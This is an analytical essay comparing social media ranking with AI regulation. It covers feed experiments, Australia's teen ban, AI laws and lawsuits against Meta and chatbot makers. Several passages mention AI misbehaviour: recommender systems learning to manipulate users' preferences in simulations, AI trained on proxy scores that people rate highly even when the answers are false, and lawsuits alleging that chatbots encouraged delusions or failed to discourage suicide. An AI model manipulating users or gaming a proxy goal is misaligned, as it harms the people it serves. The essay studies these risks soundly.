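*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit for six months around the same election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from credible outlets of varied politics. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5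 points, and lowered the study's full index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

### Where the experiments disagree

The null results from 2020 and the small effects from 2024 conflict less than they appear to. The Meta experiments could easily have missed an effect about as small as the one Stray and colleagues found. The interventions also differed. The later experiments targeted particular kinds of content, whereas a chronological feed doesn't single out hostile posts, and on Facebook and Instagram it showed users more political content.

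Studies disagree about what feeds change. Gauthier and colleagues found a change in opinions but not in feelings towards the parties, while the two re-ranking experiments found a change in feelings. An experiment that demotes hostile posts shows that such posts affect people, but assigning blame to the company also requires knowing how much hostility its own ranking had added. That takes a comparison with an unranked feed, and those comparisons have found no effect on affective polarisation.

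All of these experiments may understate the total effect, because each changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. If politicians and journalists have learned to write the kind of posts that ranking promotes, those posts appear in chronological feeds too. However, Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has been rising for about four decades. The rise began well before Facebook opened, so feeds cannot be the whole cause.

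Two findings also complicate the idea that platforms profit from hostility. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings that reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.20 minutes but increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes, which suggests that X's existing ranking was not the best available way to hold attention.

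### Russell's claim that rankers change their users

In his book, Russell goes further than the "first contact" argument. He argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will change people's preferences to make their clicks easier to predict, rather than simply show them what they already like. He adds that because people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, the algorithm will push users towards extremes.

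Whether this could happen depends on the period over which the software maximises clicks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ranker will show someone 100 political posts. If the posts are moderate, the user clicks on 10% of them, which gives 10 clicks. If they are extreme, the user clicks on only 6% of the first 50 but comes to like them and clicks on 20% of the last 50, which gives 13 clicks. A ranker trained to maximise the chance of the next click would start with moderate posts and keep choosing them, whereas one trained to maximise total clicks could learn to choose extreme posts, even with no representation of politics or of its effect on the user.

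The weighted sum described earlier scores posts one at a time, so it does not directly reward changing users, though it may change them by accident. Russell's claim therefore requires evidence that a platform trained its ranker on longer-term results, that the ranker learned to change users, and that users became more predictable as a result.

The evidence so far does not show that any company's feed has learned to manipulate its users' preferences. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes work by a Berkeley-led team, including Russell, which found that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate user preferences". The team ran its tests on simulated users. The results show that the incentive to manipulate exists and that software can learn to act on it.

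Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through outside links and their own subscriptions, contrary to the common belief that recommendations led them there step by step. The experiment on X supports Russell's general point that a feed can change its users, and for some time. But Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether those users became easier to predict, and they found no effect on partisanship or affective polarisation, where one might expect a push towards extremes to show.

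### How far the comparison reaches

Social media feeds are most comparable to advanced AI in their use of a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Developers of advanced AI also train systems to raise scores, such as the ratings that people give to answers or the share of automated tests that a program passes. People can rate a false answer highly, just as they can click on a post that doesn't satisfy them. Twitter's ranking shows that such a gap can persist in a widely used product whose predictions work well. Finding the gap may require a measure from outside the system, as when the auditors asked users what they wanted to see.

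Calling the feeds "misaligned" leaves open whose goal they failed to serve. Companies that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, so a ranker that holds attention is doing roughly what its owner wants. *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* makes the related criticism that Harris and Raskin talk about a race between companies without discussing the political economy of the technology. If the conflict is mainly between companies and their users, better methods of giving AI the intended goal would not resolve it, because the company would still choose the goal. A remedy would have to change what companies gain from engagement or what they can legally do to get it.

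The claim that feeds "went rogue" is the weakest part of the analogy. A feed ranker does not make plans, act outside its platform or resist attempts to correct it. Meta's engineers changed Facebook's ranking dozens of times in one election season, and X's users could switch to the chronological feed by choosing another tab. When companies were slow to change a harmful ranking, the resistance came from people with commercial reasons to keep it. The history of feeds therefore provides no evidence about whether a more autonomous AI would resist correction.

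The X experiment provides some evidence that correction can come too late even when the software is easy to change. People who gave up the ranked feed went on following the same accounts, and after seven weeks their opinions were no different from those of people who had kept it.

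## Social media and the cost of regulating late

Legislators can also act too late to correct a technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that societies rarely have the knowledge and the power to control a technology at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While the technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify restricting it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Control becomes harder because companies, workers and customers come to depend on the technology as it is and resist changes to it.

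Many of Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma aim to make mistakes easier to correct; he did not conclude that governments should try to foresee everything. For instance, he recommended keeping several technical options open. He also thought a system of many small units left more room to change course than a few huge ones tied to specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect his remedies.

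The dilemma has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, though often after a delay. They cleaned up cars, for example, but only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. It helped that scientists can understand a pollutant even when the machine that emits it is new. The article argues that control is harder when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Social media's harms depend heavily on how people respond to it. Many of AI's harms do too, and general-purpose AI also has uses that nobody can list in advance.

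### How the platforms became hard to change

Social media grew much faster than knowledge about it. MySpace had one million monthly users in 2004, Facebook had one billion in 2012, and by 2024 more than half the world's population used social media, according to ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*. The large experiments on Facebook's and Instagram's feeds took place in 2020, sixteen years after Facebook opened, and researchers still disagree about how feeds affect people.

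Meanwhile the platforms became harder to change, partly because of network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people join. Someone who quits Facebook on their own loses touch with friends who stay, and persuading them all to move together is nearly impossible.

Dependence on advertising was the other obstacle. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*, describe it as something of an accident. The early web had no easy way to charge tiny sums, and users expected things to be free, so companies sold advertising instead. Advertisers wanted users' attention and personal data. A rule limiting either one might have cost a start-up little in 2005, but by 2020 it threatened the main income of some of the world's largest companies.

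Governments had placed some limits on the platforms through privacy law. American law had restricted the collection of young children's data since 1998, and the European Union's general privacy law took effect in 2018. Laws written mainly for large platforms came later. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, pay for outside audits and give researchers access to data. Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) requires services to act against illegal content and to protect children from some legal but harmful material. Australia went further and set a minimum age for users.

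### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk large fines, but children and parents face no penalty. Children may still view public material without logging in.

eSafety surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the ban and about 1,000 of them again three months after it began. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Use fell less, from nearly 86% to just over 81%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban*. Half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had not yet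 asked them to confirm their age.

Some effects were unwelcome. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children also spent more time on messaging services and online games, though their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, according to *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026).

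An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), also found little effect. It followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over 16, who should be alike apart from the law. It found no clear jump in use at that age, but the sample was planned to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while rising from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which hints that the law had some effect.

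For *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed Australian teenagers in March and April 2026. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of the 16- to 18-year-olds, who are not covered by Australia's ban. If the younger group would otherwise have used these platforms at the same rate as the older one, about 27% of its would-be users were complying (1 − 63.8/87.1). Network effects may explain why the ban did not have a larger effect.

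The researchers also asked the teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would too. The average answer was about two-thirds, far above the actual level, so Bursztyn and colleagues predicted that compliance would probably fall. The revised version of their paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, reports that compliance had dropped to about 5% two months later, as predicted, though teenagers' stated intentions are only a rough guide to their behavior. Two of the researchers own shares in a company that makes digital wellness tools, and one of them runs it.

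eSafety's survey gives a slightly more hopeful picture of the social pressure. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. If that continued, complying would become less costly for a teenager.

The results support only part of the argument about regulating late. The pull of friends already on a platform is what Collingridge would have expected after two decades of growth. But a company that never asks a child's age is not enforcing the rule, and it could have ignored a similar rule in 2008. Communications minister Anika Wells blames the companies. She said in October that she expected legal action against five platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*, and the government has raised the maximum fine from A$49.5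 million to A$109.2 million. Meta says it has removed more than 1.5 million Australian accounts, as The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reported in December.

Another minister, Andrew Leigh, argued that minimum drinking ages are worth having despite imperfect compliance, according to The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*. Bursztyn and colleagues point out a weakness in the comparison: a shop can check a customer's age at the counter, whereas a teenager can open a social media app on any device at any time.

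### The lessons critics draw for AI

Sanders and Schneier argue that advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation made social media harmful, and that AI shares all five attributes. They wrote in early 2024, so some of their warnings can now be compared with events.

They predicted, largely correctly, that AI companies would come under pressure to put advertisements into conversations, where users would struggle to tell an honest recommendation from a paid one. In December 2024, Appel (2024) wrote in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that the prominent companies still leaned towards subscriptions. OpenAI now shows advertisements in ChatGPT to some users, though that does not mean that paid placements have altered the answers.

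The warning about surveillance may have been too mild. A social media company has to guess from someone's clicks that they are ill or lonely, whereas people often tell a chatbot directly. An assistant that manages someone's email and calendar needs access to even more personal information. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law to limit what companies do with this information.

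Virality is a weak point in the comparison between social media and AI. A post can reach millions because users pass it on, but a chatbot's answer normally reaches one person. Appel likewise writes that social media connects users to one another and serves material endlessly, while a chatbot usually gives one reply and waits. AI can produce material that goes viral, and Sanders and Schneier cite a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that seemed to run on ChatGPT. But that material spread on a social network, so rules for social networks could address much of the spread.

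Lock-in also works differently for AI than for social media. A person can leave a chatbot without persuading any friends to leave, so the problem that weakened Australia's ban barely arises. People stay because of what the assistant has learned about them, or because they are emotionally attached to it. Sanders and Schneier propose requiring companies to let customers take their data elsewhere. That could work better for AI than it would have for Facebook, because a file of preferences is useful to a rival service even if nobody else switches. It would do little for someone who regards a particular chatbot as a friend.

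Their prediction of monopoly is harder to judge. Several companies compete to build the best models, whereas Facebook faced less competition in its prime. But Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that AI developers depend on cloud computing, search engines, browsers and app stores, which a few large companies already dominate. Some of those companies are among the largest investors, suppliers and customers of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Chatbot developers could therefore keep competing while the companies they depend on grow more powerful.

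Ruth Appel, a communication researcher, is more interested in what regulators should do. Appel's *Position: Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation* (2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes four recommendations:

1. Counter political and other bias, and the perception of it, through transparency, researchers' access to data, oversight boards and public input.
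2. Address specific concerns, such as young people's well-being and elections, and invest in the teams that handle abuse.
3. Support computational social science, which studies society using large sets of data.
4. Take a more global view.

The recommendation about bias also applies to AI. People usually notice when a platform removes their posts, but they may never learn that a developer trained its model to avoid certain answers. Openness about such choices therefore matters more for AI, and it will be harder for outsiders to check.

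AI companies have been slow to take a global view. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, found that OpenAI's advisory council on mental health consisted of North Americans and one Briton, though people in more than 150 countries use its products. They also contrast Meta's roughly 80 pages of rules for social media posts with just over three pages for its AI. Both sit on the board Meta created to review its decisions about posts, so they have reason to favor such boards.

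Appel's paper is about the text and images that AI models generate. It is much less useful for governing AI agents that spend money or alter computer systems, because social media companies moderate nothing closely comparable.

In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Luca Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, focuses on who checks on companies. Belli writes that social media companies voluntarily gave researchers access and later withdrew it. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. In Europe, the Digital Services Act has since given researchers a legal right to some of this data.

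Chatbots are even harder to study. Researchers can collect what a feed shows, at least from public profiles, but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Outsiders can test a chatbot themselves, and many do, but that tells them little about a distressed teenager's conversations over several months. They can examine those only if users donate their records or the company opens its own. Belli also objects that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. His model is food law, which defines what "safe" means and has public authorities take samples.

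His recommendation looks like the most useful of these lessons. It addresses a demonstrated problem, which is that social media companies withdrew access they had given voluntarily. Relying on voluntary access is riskier still with AI, because chatbot conversations are private. Some legislators have begun to act on his recommendation. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon begin approving organisations that check AI risks.

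### The case against hurrying

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which also published Ambrose's criticism of chatbot bills, thinks the whole lesson is mistaken because nobody has shown that early regulation would have made social media better. People disagreed about what "better" meant, since some wanted platforms to remove more posts and others wanted fewer removed. Even those who share a goal may disagree on the means, which is why Congress has failed for years to pass a privacy law that many of its members want.

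Rules can also backfire. ITIF argues that regulation against online sex trafficking can endanger sex workers, and warns that age checks threaten privacy and free speech. Australia's ban has since provided some evidence that rules can backfire, as some parents lost track of what their children were doing. ITIF fears that hasty AI rules would hurt the United States economically as it competes with China, and would delay benefits in medicine and education. It also doubts that policymakers could have agreed on how to regulate social media twenty years ago, when they knew less, since they still cannot agree now.

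Ramzanali and Lenhart's history of privacy law suggests that lawmakers knew enough to write a basic privacy rule three decades before Facebook. In 1973, an American government committee recommended that nobody should keep secret databases about people, that individuals should be able to see and correct their records, and that data should be used only for the purpose it was collected for. Congress wrote these principles into law the next year, but chose to apply them only to federal agencies, not to companies. By the time companies had built an industry on personal data, it was much harder to change course.

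Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result of regulating late "regulatory debt", by analogy with the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline and have to fix later. Each year without a suitable law, officials have to stretch old ones to cover new products. This is a good argument against the idea that waiting does no harm. But Ramzanali and Lenhart also regard several recent AI measures as hurried patches that add to the debt, and would prefer a new expert agency. Like ITIF, they are critical of rushed legislation.

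ITIF's objection is strongest against rules that depend on a forecast of harm, such as an age limit or a ban on a particular feature, and much weaker against requirements to report incidents or admit auditors. Those requirements also cost money, but they produce the knowledge that ITIF says is missing, and a legislature can drop them fairly easily if they prove useless. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable also supports such requirements.

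### Are AI laws late?

The table shows lags from the public launch of Facebook in February 2004 and of ChatGPT in November 2022. The figures in brackets are approximate years since launch.

| Law | Launch it is measured from | Adopted | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Facebook | October 2022 (18.7) | August 2023, for the largest platforms (19.6) |
| UK Online Safety Act | Facebook | October 2023 (19.7) | March 2025 (21.1) |
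| Australia's minimum age | Facebook | November 2024 (20.8) | December 2025 (21.8) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT | June 2024 (1.5) | August 2025 (2.7) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | ChatGPT | June 2024 (1.5) | December 2027 and August 2028 (5.0 and 5.7) |
| California's SB 53 | ChatGPT | September 2025 (2.8) | January 2026 (3.1) |
| New York's RAISE Act | ChatGPT | December 2025 (3.1) | January 2027 (4.1) |
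| Illinois's SB 315 | ChatGPT | July 2026 (3.6) | January 2027 (4.1); audits from 2028 (5.1) |

By this measure, legislators have been far quicker with AI. The choice of starting point exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Facebook opened as a website for students at one university, while ChatGPT had a mass audience within months. But even after Facebook reached a billion users in 2012, about eleven years passed before the Digital Services Act applied to it.

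Counting years is also an imperfect way to compare regulatory delays, because a three-year delay may leave regulators with more to catch up on in AI than it did in social media. ChatGPT was a text chatbot when it launched, and by the time SB 53 took effect three years later, companies were selling agents that could write and run software. Facebook also changed a good deal in its first three years, but it did not gain new abilities of that kind.

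SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but leave most of the testing to the companies. Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU legislated earliest, but an amendment has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules due in August 2026 were delayed by sixteen months and those due in August 2027 by twelve, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

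The United States government can still halt a leading AI product quickly. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. However, the government relied on a law written for another purpose and gave the public little explanation.

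The claim that regulation is "too late again" is therefore wrong about the most capable models, because several legislatures have acted while the companies are still changing their products and business models. The claim is closer to the truth about chatbots and children. In October 2026, Australia's lower house passed a bill that would cover chatbots that encourage children to depend on them emotionally, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026). That was almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, and two years after a mother in Florida sued a chatbot company over her son's death.

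## Proof of harm and legal liability

The mother in Florida could sue without a new law because American courts can make companies pay for harm under laws that are decades old. In 2026, lawsuits won more changes from Meta than Congress had in the 22 years since Facebook opened. At the time, researchers were still arguing about whether social media harms most teenagers.

### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

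Depression, anxiety and self-harm among American teenagers, especially girls, began to rise steeply in the early 2010s, as smartphones and Instagram spread. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt argues that phones and social media caused much of the rise by taking children away from sleep, play and friends. He points to the timing, similar rises in several other countries, and surveys in which girls who use social media heavily report more depression than girls who use it lightly.

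Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in the journal *Nature* and rejected its central claim. She wrote that hundreds of researchers, herself included, had looked for large effects and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. She thinks studies that follow the same teenagers over time tend to show that those who already have problems go on to use social media more. Haidt replies that rival explanations, such as the 2008 financial crisis, do not fit the timing in so many countries.

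The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had supplied some of the best-known evidence on Odgers's side. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), they analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents. Researchers can measure screen use and well-being in many ways and report only the most striking combination, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of defensible combinations and looked at all the results. Technology use was negatively associated with well-being, but it accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation, and regularly eating potatoes had a nearly as negative association.

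Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this average lumped television with social media and boys with girls. Haidt puts the correlation for girls and social media alone at roughly 0.15 to 0.2. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. A correlation of 0.2 explains 4%, which is ten times as much but still leaves 96% to other factors.

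*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), a later paper by Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, partly supported Haidt's position. In British data, heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, about 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, and again at 19 for both. The two sides therefore agree more about the numbers than their public dispute suggests. They disagree mainly about what causes the association, which surveys are poorly suited to settling.

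### Paying people to log off

Experiments can give better evidence of cause. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues studied 1,661 American Facebook users who were willing to leave the site for four weeks for $102 or less, and randomly chose some of them to do so. Those who left gained about an hour of free time a day and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than those who stayed, but they knew less about the news.

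A much larger team, again including Allcott, repeated the test before the 2020 election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the comparison group did so for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. If well-being follows a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd.

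These experiments are good evidence that the two platforms made adults slightly less happy on average. They are weak evidence about adolescents, because nobody under 18 took part. An exploratory analysis found that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect, which fits Haidt's concern about girls, but exploratory results often fail to replicate. Participants also knew whether they had logged off, which may have affected their answers. And six weeks without an app cannot undo whatever effects several years of use had.

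Such experiments also cannot show how quitting would affect a whole society, because each participant quit while most of their friends stayed. A girl might gain much more if her whole class quit Instagram with her, which is Haidt's main argument for collective limits.

Facebook's early history provides a partial test of whether social media harms mental health. The site opened to American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006, so *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) could compare campuses that had it with campuses that did not have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is the effect of a whole community joining, and it is about the same size as the effects of one person leaving. But the students were mostly over 18, and Facebook then had no feed ranked to hold their attention.

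A small average effect can include serious harm to a few people. If one user in 25 became worse off by 1.5 standard deviations and the other 24 were unaffected, the average effect would be 0.06 standard deviations, the same as the Facebook result. Public health officials want to know the average, but a jury hearing one person's case has to decide whether the product harmed that person. In a civil case, the jury only has to find this more likely than not.

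### Section 230 and the turn to product design

For years, most suits against social media companies ended before they reached a jury. Section 230, a US law, protects online services from liability for users' posts by forbidding courts to treat a service as the publisher or speaker of "any information provided by another information content provider" (govinfo).

Lawyers for young users and their families therefore sued over features that the companies built themselves, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. They used the law on dangerous physical products. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* explains that under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

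Courts disagreed about whether Section 230 barred claims over platform design. The federal judge overseeing a large group of the cases had dismissed some of these claims, according to the law firm Benesch. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts took the opposite view and let the state's claims against Meta go ahead, according to EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026). That August a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not make companies immune from being sued, so thousands of cases could continue, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026).

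Eric Goldman criticises the Massachusetts ruling in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*. He reads the ruling as saying that the law protects a company's choice of what to publish but not how to present it. The two are hard to separate. Endless scrolling through weather reports would probably harm nobody, so a plaintiff who blames the scrolling is usually also complaining about the content. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly raised this objection during the first trial in Los Angeles.

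### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

New Mexico was the first state to win at trial. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in 2023 under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that the company misled the public about risks to teenagers' mental health and about sexual exploitation on its platforms. *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (Prokop, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 on each of two counts for 37,500 users, a total of $375 million. New Mexico had asked for the same penalty for all of Meta's 207,800 monthly teenage users in the state, or about $2.1 billion.

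In August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the platforms, including better age checks, a cap on younger users' hours and limits on how chatbots interact with children. Meta said it would appeal. Torrez complained that the law dated from 1970 and was not written with companies of Meta's size in mind (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026).

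The day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury in Los Angeles decided the first case brought by an individual, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. It found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has appealed, arguing that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported.

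No other individual has yet obtained a verdict in the Los Angeles cases. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled the next case, and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Two more teenagers' claims were due to be heard together in November. Meta settled with the second teenager after jury selection began, The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reported, and Snap, the last defendant, settled days later, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Settlements pay plaintiffs quickly, but they leave other families and companies with only one jury's view of what the law requires.

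The state cases needed a different kind of proof from the one researchers were arguing over, because a state suing for deception has to show that what a company told the public differed from what it knew. In the federal trial that opened in Oakland, California, in August, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted. The states also accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app, even though few of them used it. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes both episodes. Evidence like this can persuade a court even if social media's average effect on mental health turns out to be tiny.

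### What Meta agreed to

On 26 August, in the second week of the Oakland trial, Meta settled with nearly all the states without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay up to about $18 billion over ten years, including $1 billion under a separate agreement with Texas (States Newsroom, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). Florida refused to join, and New Mexico had its own judgment.

Meta's settlement guarantees the states about $12.7 billion. According to Meta's announcement (2026), they will get the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pay a matching sum. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. The condition gives state officials a financial reason to press Meta's competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*,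 calls this condition a bounty and could find no precedent for it. TikTok soon made a similar bargain with Alabama, which receives $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

By default, Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and it will block most of both apps for them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift the daily limit. Direct messages are exempt. Meta will hide "like" counts by default, mute most notifications during school hours and pay for an independent auditor, who will report to the states each year for five years. Most of the terms last ten years, but Meta has committed to the daily limit and the night-time block for only five unless its competitors join.

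The agreement leaves personalised recommendations and targeted advertising in place, as Anadolu points out. Teenagers can choose a feed that Meta does not personalise, and parents can require it, but the ranked feed remains the default. The ranked feed was the feature most closely tied to the charge that the platforms pursue the wrong goal. According to Arab News, Béjar objects that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and argues that rationing alcohol or cigarettes to two hours a day would not make them healthy. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, worries instead that age checks will intrude on every user's privacy and that limits will ignore children's individual needs.

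The sums look very different beside Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

| Award or agreement | Amount | Time Meta took to earn it in 2025 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. (shared with YouTube) | $6 million | 16 minutes | Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico, harm to children | $942 million | 1.7 days | Meta plans to appeal |
| Settlement, guaranteed part | $12.7 billion | 23 days | Agreed |
| Settlement, full amount | $18 billion | 33 days | Depends on competitors |
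| New Mexico, data privacy | $25 billion | 45 days | Meta plans to appeal |

Spread over ten years, the full settlement costs Meta $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of its 2025 revenue. Meta told investors to expect a charge of about $10 billion, close to the present value of ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion at 5% interest. Its shares rose about 1% that day. The four states leading the trial had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion, and *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (Cobb, 2026) cites an estimate that the case could have cost up to $1.4 trillion.

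Meta's earnings from the conduct the states objected to are a better yardstick for deterrence than its total revenue. Platforms do not publish their income from children, but Raffoul and colleagues (2023) estimated in *PLOS ONE* that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. Compared with that figure, $1.8 billion a year is a substantial cost. But Meta owes this fixed sum whether or not its feeds become safer, so any further deterrence has to come from the auditor, the courts' power to enforce the terms and the thousands of suits still pending.

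The settlement brought changes that legislation had not. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that some of them would have been hard to get through a legislature. The largest penalty in the table came from a case about data privacy and hate speech, in which a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users. In that case, too, the state did not have to prove that anyone became ill.

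### Lawsuits over chatbots

AI companies already face similar suits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits make related claims, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Parents have also sued Google, alleging that their child suffered a psychological crisis after using its Gemini chatbot in a school application, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health*, which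 cites CNBC.

Section 230 will probably help chatbot developers less than it helped Meta, because they built the software that composes the answers. Developers may argue instead that the answers are speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over a Character.AI chatbot, and let most of her claims proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

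Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. That price would cover about five awards the size of K.G.M.'s if no other creditors were paid.

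### When liability deters

The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if someone can trace the harm to the company, the victims or a state acting for them can sue, and the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out much of this reasoning. It argues that safety rules set in advance have the advantage over liability when defendants cannot pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape suit.

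Chatbot cases can meet the first condition better than social media cases did. Lawyers in a social media case have to reconstruct thousands of posts and guess which mattered, whereas a chatbot conversation leaves a record of what the chatbot told one person and when. That record gives a jury something specific to judge, though it does not prove that the conversation caused a death, because many people who confide in a chatbot were already in distress. Such records will be common, since about 12% of American teenagers have turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center figures in Education Week.

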